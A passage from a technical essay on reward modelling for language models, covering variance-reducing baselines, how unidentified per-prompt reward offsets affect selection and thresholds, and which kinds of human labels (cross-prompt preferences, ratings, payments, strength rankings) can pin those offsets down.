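For example, a policy with one parameter might write response A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and response B otherwise. At $\theta = 0$ both responses are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, multiplying the score by the gradient gives an update of 0.5 after sampling A and 0 after sampling B, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores changes the updates to 5.5 and −5. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises to 5.25, so estimating the mean to the same precision takes 441 times as many samples.

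The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$, a number that depends on the prompt but not on the sampled response. By the same calculation, this doesn't change the average update. In the example, the mean reward is 10.5, and subtracting it gives an update of 0.25 whichever response we sample. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) says that the policy's expected reward on the prompt is the baseline that minimises variance, although *BASIS* (2026) notes that this requires suitable conditions.

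One way to estimate that baseline is to sample several responses to each prompt. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes RLOO, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. According to *BNPO* (2025), GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Either subtraction removes $c(x)$ exactly, because every response in the group has the same offset.

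A baseline averaged over a batch of different prompts removes only the average offset. Simple implementations of REINFORCE, such as a code example from Lambert, use this kind of baseline, as does REINFORCE++. *BASIS* notes that such a baseline may be a poor estimate of an individual prompt's expected reward.

Whitening a mixed batch (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) doesn't solve this. Suppose half the batch comes from a prompt with scores of 0 and 1, and half from a prompt with scores of 20 and 21. The batch mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is about 10. After whitening, the first prompt's scores are −1.05 and −0.95, and the second's are 0.95 and 1.05. Updates then make every sampled response to the first prompt less likely and every sampled response to the second more likely, regardless of quality. The difference between a good and a bad response to the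 same prompt also shrinks from 1 to 0.1. *REINFORCE++*, a page in the documentation for the training library Swift, describes a variant that avoids both problems by subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation.

For a fixed total number of responses, sampling several per prompt means using fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares one response to each of $B$ prompts with eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts. With equally good baselines, the gradients were less noisy when there were more prompts. The paper therefore estimates the baseline from the policy's internal states instead of from several responses per prompt.

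Subtracting the score of a single reference response takes less computation. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) does this because the typical reward level differed from task to task. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes earlier work that used a human-written response in the same way, and treats that response's score as a one-sample estimate of the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$.

### Pooled selection

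Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Here are each prompt's scores, from highest to lowest:

| Prompt | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A developer who wants five responses for further training can take the best one for each prompt. Pooled selection instead takes the five highest-scoring responses in the whole table, which gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth.

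Adding 0.35 to every score in the last row does not change the best response to each prompt, but the five highest scores are now 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.8. Two responses to the fifth prompt enter the top five, replacing its only response to the first prompt and one of its two responses to the third. An offset below 0.1 for the fifth prompt would not have changed the top five, because that prompt's best response would still have scored less than 0.7.

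Offsets can produce any division of the places among the prompts. If no two responses to the same prompt are tied, we can keep the best $k_x$ responses to each prompt $x$, for a total of $K$, by choosing $c(x)$ so that exactly $k_x$ of that prompt's scores are above zero. Pooled selection then keeps the $K$ responses with positive scores. In Lambert's example, five places can be divided among five prompts with four responses each in 121 ways, and same-prompt labels are consistent with all of them.

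The harm from a wrong offset depends on which responses it swaps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the change in the kept set's average quality equals the fraction of the set that changed times the difference in average quality between the responses that entered and those that left. If 40 percent of the set changes and the new responses are half a rating point worse on average, the set's average falls by 0.2 points. They also measured such losses in released reward models when they subtracted each prompt's estimated average score.

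### Score thresholds and compute budgets

Some systems accept any response that scores above a fixed threshold $t$. Adding an offset $c(x)$ to the reward has the same effect as changing the threshold for prompt $x$ to $t - c(x)$, because $r(x,y) + c(x) > t$ is equivalent to $r(x,y) > t - c(x)$. In the first pair of score tables for the poems and programs, with a threshold of 1.8, only poem A passes under the first set of scores. Under the second set, which fits the labels equally well, poem A and all three programs pass.

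Pooled selection keeps a fixed number of responses, but the number that pass a threshold can vary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30 percent of responses to half of the prompts in HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models. The two collections contain responses from different sources, and one might have better responses, so this difference does not by itself show that the offsets were wrong. Either way, a developer could not rely on such a threshold to keep a fixed share of new data.

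Whether a wrong offset changes how a compute budget should be divided among prompts depends on the allocation rule. Suppose a system samples several responses to each prompt and returns the best. Each sample is equally likely to score 0 or 1 for prompt 1, and 0 or 4 for prompt 2. With $n$ samples, the expected best score is $1 - 2^{-n}$ for prompt 1 and $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ for prompt 2. If both prompts must receive an answer and the budget is six samples, giving two to prompt 1 and four to prompt 2 maximizes the expected total. Adding 10 to all of prompt 1's scores doesn't change the best division, because it raises the total by 10 however we divide the samples.

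Other rules do depend on the offset. Suppose the system keeps sampling until a response scores above 3. It would never finish with prompt 1, but if we add 10 to that prompt's scores, it would stop at the first sample. Or suppose the system can draw only one sample across both prompts, and an unanswered prompt counts as zero. The expected score from answering is 0.5 for prompt 1 and 2 for prompt 2, so the system answers prompt 2. Adding 10 to prompt 1's scores raises its expected score to 10.5 and reverses the choice.

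### An agent choosing between two rooms

The mean-reward proof assumes a fixed distribution of contexts. An agent whose actions affect which context it enters breaks that assumption.

Suppose a robot can enter either a kitchen or a workshop and do one task there. Annotators have compared the two kitchen tasks with each other and the two workshop tasks with each other, but never a kitchen task with a workshop task. Both columns below fit these comparisons.

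| Room and task | Workshop offset 0 | Workshop offset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, wash the dishes | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen, wipe the table | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop, sort the screws | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Workshop, sweep the floor | 0 | 2 |

In both columns, people prefer washing to wiping 73 percent of the time and sorting to sweeping 62 percent of the time. The robot also does the same task in each room. But it enters the kitchen when the offset is 0 and the workshop when it is 2, with the switch at 0.5.

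If the true offset is 2 and the robot uses 0, it loses 1.5 in reward on every trip. People shown the two results would prefer the workshop task 82 percent of the time.

This is consistent with the result that potential shaping never changes the best policy, because shaping also adjusts the reward for moving between rooms. With a discount rate of 0.9, setting $\Phi = -2$ in the workshop and $\Phi = 0$ in the corridor raises every return that starts in the workshop by 2 and lowers the reward for walking from the corridor into the workshop by 1.8. From the corridor, the extra 2 is worth only 1.8 because it comes one step later, so the two changes cancel. Labels collected inside the rooms never cover the walk through the door, so the learned reward may not include the 1.8 reduction.

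Comparing whole trips that begin in the corridor would solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, with Bradley-Terry noise, leave only two things undetermined. These are potential shaping with equal values at all starting states, and the rewards for moves the robot can never make. Neither affects the best policy in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another where the agent can reach very different states. This warning would apply to a robot trained separately in each room and then placed in the corridor.

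A wrong offset can also matter when actions only change the probability of reaching the workshop. If one action leads there 70 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, an offset of 2 changes the difference in their expected rewards by 0.6. A chatbot trained on the total score of a conversation could face a similar choice, because its replies influence what the user asks next. If the reward model scores all responses about poetry too highly, the chatbot can raise its total score by steering the conversation towards poetry.

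### Offset and scale

When the prompts are fixed, comparing a gain on one with a loss on another doesn't require knowing the offset. Suppose a change to a language model raises its reward on a programming prompt by 1 and lowers its reward on an equally common poetry prompt by 0.6. The mean reward rises by 0.2, and any offset cancels because each prompt appears both before and after the change.

But this calculation assumes that one point is worth the same on both prompts. If a point on the poetry prompt is worth twice as much, the loss is 1.2 and the change makes things worse on average. The developer therefore needs a common scale. Data on what people would pay for each improvement could in principle provide one without determining the offset.

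The Bradley-Terry model sets a scale through the annotators' inconsistency. Skalse and colleagues explain that its assumption about noise makes the size of a reward difference measurable. Without noise, labels would show only which item is better. But people may judge some kinds of item more consistently than others. Suppose an improvement of equal value makes people choose the better program 88 percent of the time but the better poem only 62 percent of the time. The fitted gaps are 2 for the programs and 0.5 for the poems. A policy trained on these scores would make three poems worse to improve one program, since it would gain 2 and lose only 1.5.

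Scale doesn't affect best-of-n, because multiplying all of a prompt's scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. It does affect KL-penalised training, where multiplying a prompt's scores by $a(x)$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $a(x)$. The policy therefore moves further from the reference on prompts with larger score differences.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The division removes differences in scale between prompts, along with any real information in those differences. If two responses to one prompt score 0 and 0.1, and two responses to another score 0 and 10, both pairs become −1 and 1. Training then gives a trivial improvement on the first prompt the same weight as a large one on the second. Subtracting the mean doesn't cause this problem when the prompts are fixed, because the optimal policy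 doesn't depend on a constant shift in a prompt's rewards.

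## Labelling studies: which judgements carry information about the offset

Besides picking the better of two responses to one prompt, annotators can rate a response, put a price on an improvement, or compare a poem with a program directly. Before paying for such labels, a developer can check whether the labels could determine an offset by writing down the loss that one label adds in training, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, and seeing whether $c$ cancels.

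| Judgement | Loss for one label | Change inside the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two responses to one prompt | $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ | None |
| Preference between responses to different prompts | $-\log \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big)$ | $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$ |
| Win against a common anchor item with score $r_0$ | $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_0\big)$ | $c(x) - c_0$ |
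| Rating $h$ | $\big(r(x,y) - h\big)^2$ | $c(x)$ |
| Satisfaction level $h$ | $-\log P\big(h \text{ given } r(x,y)\big)$ | $c(x)$ |
| Payment $w$ to replace $y$ with $y'$ | $\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$ | None |
| Ranking of preferences by strength | Depends only on differences $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$ | None |

Label types with "None" in the last column leave the offset undetermined, however many labels the developer buys. The other types constrain it, but they give the right value only if people can make the judgement reliably and apply the same standard in every context.

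### Preferences between responses to different prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected what they call joint preferences, in which an annotator compares two prompt-response pairs with different prompts. They used open-ended conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and summaries of Reddit posts. For each prompt, they picked one response at random and paired it with a response to another prompt. Annotators judged accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and could call a pair equal.

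In one pair, the first response suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin and need a bath. The second declined to give a chilli recipe. Each had lost to another response to its own prompt. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because only that response answered the question it was given.

Such judgements were usually possible. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators named a winner 71 percent of the time and called the rest ties. Agreement between people was somewhat lower than for ordinary comparisons:

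| Dataset | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Helpfulness conversations | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The two figures for different prompts average 65.4 percent, although the paper's text gives 68 percent. The larger drop for summaries may reflect the extra work of reading two posts instead of one.

Ordinary preferences are not very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 same-prompt comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent for preferences that were strong at first and 59 percent for slight ones. The sample is small and the two papers measure different kinds of agreement, but joint preferences do not look unusually noisy by comparison.

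Bansal and colleagues were also surprised to find that when annotators compared a response that had won its same-prompt comparison with one that had lost, they failed to prefer the winner 48 percent of the time. They preferred the loser in 19 percent of these joint comparisons and saw a tie in 28 percent. The researchers conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. Some of the reversals are probably noise, but fixed scores with different offsets would also produce reversals, and those would provide information that same-prompt labels lack. In the second set of scores for the poems and programs, for example, program E loses to program D but still scores 2.5 more than poem B, which beats poem C.

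The training method in the paper has room for this information. DPO's implied reward uses the probability of a response given its prompt. The joint version uses the probability of the prompt and response together, which splits into two parts:

$$\tau \log \frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi_0(x,y)} = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \tau \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it acts as an offset. Making a prompt more probable under the language model raises the implied reward of all responses to it.

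Both datasets paired responses of the same kind, a summary with a summary or a conversation with a conversation. Bansal and colleagues expect problems when the prompts are very different, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. Annotators might then favour helpful responses over harmful ones, or the reverse, regardless of quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest choosing which pairs to compare by how similar the prompts are. Those comparisons would still determine all the offsets if chains of similar prompts connect the whole dataset. But if no such chain connects poems to programs, the rule would exclude the comparisons that the developer needs.

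### Comparisons with a common anchor

A developer could instead have annotators compare every response with the same anchor, such as a poem of middling quality. Each label then relates one prompt's offset to the anchor's. This is the star-shaped design that kept errors small in the example with 100 prompts. Any peculiarity in how people judge the anchor affects every estimate, so a second anchor is a useful check. As with any cross-context pair, the anchor should be close in quality to the responses it is compared with.

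A reference response to the same prompt does not serve this purpose, because it shares the offset.

The anchor can also be a standard of quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two responses to a prompt was better and by how much. The form also had an option, "Neither response is valid", for when both were too bad for a winner to matter. Choosing it places both responses below a fixed standard, so it carries information about the offset, unlike the form's six preference options. The researchers excluded these answers from the dataset, as a Bradley-Terry loss on same-prompt pairs cannot use them.

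### Absolute ratings

Ratings extend this idea to several levels. Suppose $n$ responses to one prompt have scores $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, with means $\bar r$ and $\bar h$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big((r_j - \bar r) - (h_j - \bar h)\big)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

The first part depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second pulls the mean score towards the mean rating. If two responses have scores of 1 and −1 and ratings of 4 and 2, the first part is zero and the second is 9. Adding 3 to both scores removes the error.

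The fitted offset therefore includes any difference in how people use the scale. If raters give programs one point more than poems of equal quality, the model learns that extra point. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes rater training intended to prevent such differences. About 200 annotators in the United States received written criteria for every level, completed a course, and took a test in which they rated 35 responses.

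A consistent scale may still not measure what the developer wants to know. The guide in *HelpSteer2* (2024) reserves a 4 for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" and a 0 for one that missed the point completely. These ratings measure success at the task in the prompt, so a perfect limerick and a perfect sorting program both earn a 4. They can show that one response failed and another succeeded, but not that one task matters more than the other.

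Ratings sometimes differ systematically between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings across 378 HelpSteer prompts was between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. When they split each prompt's four responses into two pairs, the pairs' mean ratings had a correlation of 0.38. In HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was only 2% across 10,160 training prompts, so one response's rating is almost no help in predicting the rating of the other response to the same prompt.

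The two datasets differ in their responses, raters and procedures, so the paper's results cannot show which difference matters. A share near zero means the ratings contain little evidence that some prompts generally have better responses than others. The ratings are still useful for offsets, because the squared error penalises a model that scores all responses to one prompt too highly. A high share could also come from the raters, because if one lenient person rates all the responses to a prompt, the responses will look better than they are.

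Absolute labels such as vote counts can reflect things unrelated to quality. In a set of Reddit posts, differences between posts accounted for 49% of the variation in log vote counts. This fell to 39% after Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted for how many people had probably seen each post.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

When two responses answer the same prompt, we can check their ratings against direct preferences. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate both responses from 0 to 4 and then choose between them. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of cases, so a five-level scale misses some differences that people notice.

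Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 6,667 HelpSteer2 training pairs come from this data. The preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 of them, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121.

This consistency is partly due to the procedure, since the same people gave both labels in one sitting. The researchers also filtered the labels heavily, keeping the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropping pairs where even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878 after filtering. The published figure for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings is 0.791. Removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement, so these numbers are a better measure of consistency in the cleaned dataset than of how well two people would agree on a new pair.

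Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found much less consistency in an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and preferences independently, then converted the ratings into preferences. The two kinds of label disagreed in nearly 60 percent of 500 human comparisons. Most of these disagreements were between a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The methods produced opposite winners in about 14 percent of comparisons, and when both produced a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

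Individual ratings in that study differed from the rounded average of three other people's ratings by 1.08 points on average. Bansal, Dang and Grover add that responses to complex instructions are hard to rate, such as a request for a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespeare's style. An error of one point matters a great deal when each prompt has its own offset, estimated from only two ratings. It matters less for an offset between two large domains, because independent errors average out over many responses.

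### Satisfaction labels from conversations

Users also give absolute judgements without filling in a form. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer how satisfied users were with a chatbot's response from their next message. After removing neutral cases, they had about 186,000 labels at four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

They trained a reward model with ordinal regression, which predicts the probability that the label exceeds each level. For a label $h$ the loss is

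$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[\mathbf{1}(h > k) \log P(h > k) + \mathbf{1}(h \le k) \log P(h \le k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the usual form of such a model, $P(h > k) = \sigma(r(x,y) - b_k)$, and every prompt shares the thresholds $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. The thresholds act as three common anchors. Raising the scores for one prompt changes its predicted satisfaction, so the labels constrain its offset. Only a shift of all the scores and thresholds together remains free.

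In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent gave no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. To find more positive cases, Peng and colleagues relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they resembled a nearby message in which the same user was pleased. Of the 20 examples they checked, 18 supported this rule.

Users may also complain more readily in some contexts. Suppose poems and programs are equally good, and users praise 2 of each. They complain about 50 programs, because broken code is easy to notice, but only 10 poems. After neutral cases are removed, 17 percent of the labels for poems are positive, compared with 4 percent for programs. This gives poems a false advantage of 1.6 in log-odds.

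Refusals are a real example of context-dependent bias, because users often react badly when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct about 572 labels biased in this way, roughly 0.3 percent of the dataset. Without this correction, their smaller model's accuracy on a test of appropriate refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. The test compares responses to the same prompt, so it does not measure an offset, but the drop shows how much a small group of labels with a shared bias can change a model.

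The paper also tests whether reward models can separate satisfied from dissatisfied users across 948 different conversations. WildReward did better than models trained on pairwise preferences. But the test labels came from much the same process as the training labels, so any habit users have of complaining more about programs would appear in both sets and count as correct.

### Payments for improvements

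Willingness to pay adds a different kind of information. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) first prove that if the data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, no training algorithm can always select the model that the developer would most prefer from those available.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt, and model 2 is better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their datasets are identical. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them. In the paper's illustration, model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error, while model 2 improves the style of two other answers.

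This theorem concerns trade-offs between prompts. Offsets cancel because both models answer both prompts, but the developer still needs to know how much each improvement is worth.

The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and would do the same when the flaw is dangerous medical advice. The two choice rates would be nearly the same, although removing the dangerous advice matters far more.

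Five annotators made a total of more than 25,000 judgements about how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another. According to the annotators, naming an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing between the responses. In one example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was valued at 6.34. An improvement to an already adequate definition of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

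A model trained on these payments had a 55.92 percent lower squared error on held-out payments than one trained with DPO on choices alone. This shows that people's stated amounts follow a pattern a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that choices contain no such information, because DPO's implied rewards are not in units of money, and that mismatch can itself increase the error.

The payment loss contains only the difference $r(x,y') - r(x,y)$, so $c(x)$ cancels. Multiplying the scores by 2 does change the loss, which is why payments can fix a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum prove in an appendix that two reward functions give the same preferences over models exactly when

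$$r_1(x,y) = a\, r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

for one positive number $a$ and any function $b$. Even perfect payment data would leave $b(x)$ free.

A different question about money could constrain the offset. If annotators said how much they would pay for a poem or a program rather than get no answer, each amount would measure $r(x,y)$ relative to no answer. To compare the two amounts, we would have to assume that getting no answer is equally bad for both prompts, which is doubtful if one user wants a limerick and the other has a failing server.

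### Rankings of preference strength

ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al.) uses rougher evidence of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly an annotator answered or how many annotators agreed. These signals are hard to compare between people, since some always answer quickly. The method therefore groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks them by strength only within each group.

Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the predicted score differences between winner and loser for the comparisons in a group, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest. The loss is

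$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_m} + 1}.$$

The 1 comes from an artificial last entry in the ranking. The difference for this entry is always zero, so the loss pushes the real differences above zero. With a single comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

A group can contain comparisons from many prompts, so the method can learn that program E beats program F by more than poem A beats poem B. But each $s_j$ is a difference within one prompt, so that prompt's offset cancels before the ranking begins. The artificial entry anchors only differences, so it does not connect the prompts either.

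In the main test on language data, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked preferences by agreement among four annotators. This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and response times worked poorly.

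Wang and colleagues used stated strength more directly. One of their losses requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference, and another gives stronger preferences more weight:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big), \qquad -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. The offset cancels from both. A developer could therefore collect detailed information about how much better one poem is than another and still have no evidence about how poems compare with programs.

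### Is "better" meaningful across prompts?

The remaining labels all rely on people being able to judge responses to different prompts by one standard. But "Is this poem better than this program?" arguably has no answer until we name a purpose. The poem may answer its prompt more fully while the program saves its user more time, and we could also ask which would be more useful for training a programming assistant. Each of these questions gives a different offset, so if annotators choose their own, the fitted offset is a mixture of the answers.

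Agreement between annotators does not settle whether their judgements carry information about the offset. The 62 to 69 percent agreement that Bansal and colleagues found may reflect a shared understanding of the task. They prompted ChatGPT, which labelled most of their data, to judge which response better answered its own instruction. That question is clear, but narrower than asking which response is better.

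The opposing view is that any system dividing effort between poems and programs already compares them. A filter that keeps a poem and discards a program has ranked them, whether or not anyone thinks the ranking is meaningful. If no one collects cross-context labels, the network's starting weights and training method determine that ranking. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar complaint. In one DPO run, the loss on 27 percent of validation prompts ended higher than it began, and they describe such trade-offs as arbitrary because no data guided them.

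This argument applies only to systems that compare responses to different prompts. A chatbot that must answer every prompt and uses best-of-n never ranks a poem against a program. The appendix theorem on payments supports the first view in this case. Even if we knew all of a developer's preferences among models that answer the same prompts, $b(x)$ would remain undetermined, because those preferences don't determine whether the poem is better than the program.

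When a developer must choose which items to keep or which prompts to answer, annotators can judge with the purpose of that choice in mind. If the purpose is to remove failed answers from a dataset, they could judge how well each response did what its prompt asked. If it is to select examples for training a programming assistant, they could judge which item would improve the assistant more. A good poem might rank above a mediocre program by the first criterion but below it by the second, so labels collected for one decision may give the wrong offset for the other.

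## Training experiments with supervision across prompts

Labels that constrain an offset are most useful if a reward model can generalize from them to new prompts. Two sets of experiments have added cross-prompt information to the training data. In the first, rankings within each prompt improved, but no offset can affect those rankings. In the second, selections across prompts improved, but the model had a rating target for every training prompt, which is much more information than a few cross-context labels provide.

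### Same-prompt and cross-prompt labels

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) compared two ways of allocating 40,000 preference labels. The paper is the conference version of the one whose convergence theorem we discussed earlier.

The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with about 42,000 training prompts in each set. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) wrote ten responses to every training prompt. In place of human judges, an existing reward model scored the responses, and a simulated annotator chose the higher-scoring response in each pair with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the score gap and $\beta$ sets the annotator's reliability. With the default $\beta = 1$, about 28 percent of same-prompt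 labels were wrong for harmlessness and about 30 percent for helpfulness.

Each label compared either two random responses to one prompt (the same-prompt condition) or two prompt-response pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset (the cross-prompt condition). The researchers trained small reward models on each kind of label, using numerical embeddings of the text as input. One was a Bradley-Terry network, and two were classifiers that predict whether an item wins without seeing its opponent.

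To test the reward models, Sun and colleagues had each language model write 500 responses to each of more than 2,200 new prompts, and the reward model picked the best response to each prompt. They then checked how highly the labelling model scored these picks. Cross-prompt labels led to better picks on both datasets. The researchers call the gains "substantial improvements" but show them in charts without listing their sizes. In the longer version of the paper, they found the same pattern on prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset.

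Two further conditions show when the cross-prompt labels helped. The researchers ranked the ten responses to each prompt by the labelling model's score. For the "similar" condition they kept the two middle responses, and for the "diversified" condition they kept the best and the worst.

When responses to the same prompt were similar, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels still worked well. With diversified responses, cross-prompt labels lost most of their advantage but did no obvious harm. Across all conditions, they helped most when responses to the same prompt had similar scores. Randomly chosen responses had score gaps about as small as those in the similar condition, so ordinary preference datasets may have the same problem.

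### Why the cross-prompt labels helped

Sun and colleagues explain the gains by the larger difference in quality between responses to different prompts. A larger difference is easier to judge, so fewer labels are wrong. Let $\xi(\Delta)$ be the probability that an annotator orders two items correctly when their scores differ by $\Delta$. Their theorem on annotation quality then says

$$\mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)|\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\xi\big(|r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)|\big).$$

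The left side is the average accuracy of same-prompt labels, and the right side is the average accuracy of labels on two independently drawn prompts. The theorem assumes that each prompt's scores follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution whose centre and width can vary between prompts. It also assumes that $\xi$ rises with the gap but levels off.

As a simple example, suppose the scores for two prompts are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The gap between two responses to the first prompt has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1$, and for the second prompt it is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_2$. The gap between a response to the first prompt and a response to the second has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, which is at least the average of the other two. Because $\xi$ levels off, the extra accuracy on the prompt with widely spread scores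 can't make up for the lost accuracy on the other. If the prompts also have different average scores, the gap between their responses is typically larger still, which raises accuracy further.

For example, if the scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 1$, annotators label about 73 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. (The paper gives 67.5 percent because it omits the doubling of variance from subtracting one score from another.) If the prompts' average scores also have a standard deviation of 1, annotators label about 78 percent of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

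However, an accurate label doesn't necessarily teach the model much. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a match between a world chess champion and a beginner says little about how good either player is. In a linear reward model, a comparison with feature difference $d$ and win probability $p$ contributes information

$$p(1-p)\, d\, d^\top.$$

The most informative pairs therefore differ a lot in their features but have similar rewards. Cross-prompt pairs usually differ in more features than same-prompt pairs, so they could help by being more informative as well as by having more accurate labels. The comparison of 40,000 labels doesn't separate these two explanations.

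Shen and colleagues study methods for choosing which pairs to label, and report that including cross-prompt pairs significantly improves labelling efficiency. They recommend D-optimality, which selects the pairs whose labels would most increase the determinant of the information matrix. In the earlier example with a quality feature and an "is code" feature, a version of this rule that accounts for existing labels would strongly favour comparisons between poems and programs.

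Suppose existing labels and a weak prior provide 100 units of information about the quality weight, while the prior alone provides 1 unit about the code weight. One more comparison between two poems that differ by 1 in quality raises the determinant by 0.2 percent. A comparison between a poem and a program with the same quality difference and predicted chance of winning raises it by 20 percent. The rule can select such a pair only if the developer includes cross-context pairs among the candidates.

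### What best-of-500 cannot measure

Sun and colleagues test their reward models using best-of-n with 500 responses to each prompt. Offsets don't affect best-of-n, so a reward model with completely wrong offsets could get a perfect result. Their experiment therefore shows that cross-prompt labels can improve rankings within prompts, but not whether the resulting models can compare responses to different prompts.

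The source of the labels is a second limitation. Sun and colleagues credit the helpfulness labelling model to Dong and colleagues (2023). Reward models for Anthropic's data are usually trained on its human comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt. If the labelling models were trained this way, their training did not determine the offsets between prompts. A new reward model that perfectly reproduced their cross-prompt preferences would then copy offsets that may be arbitrary.

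The simulated annotators would treat even a meaningless offset as a difference in quality. If the labelling model arbitrarily gave every program 3 extra points, the annotators would prefer a program to an otherwise equal poem 95 percent of the time. These labels would be highly accurate under the theorem's definition, which measures accuracy against the labelling model's scores. Human annotators might not share this preference for programs, and their labels could be noisier. The simulation also assumes that a given score gap is equally easy to judge within a prompt and across prompts, but Bansal and colleagues found slightly lower human agreement across prompts.

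Even in the cross-prompt condition, the comparison graph has at least 40,000 components, because two responses to each of 40,000 prompts make 80,000 items and each of the 40,000 comparisons reduces the number of components by at most one. A tabular model would still have a free constant for each component, so any ability to compare the prompts would have to come from the network's shared parameters.

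### A measure of selected quality

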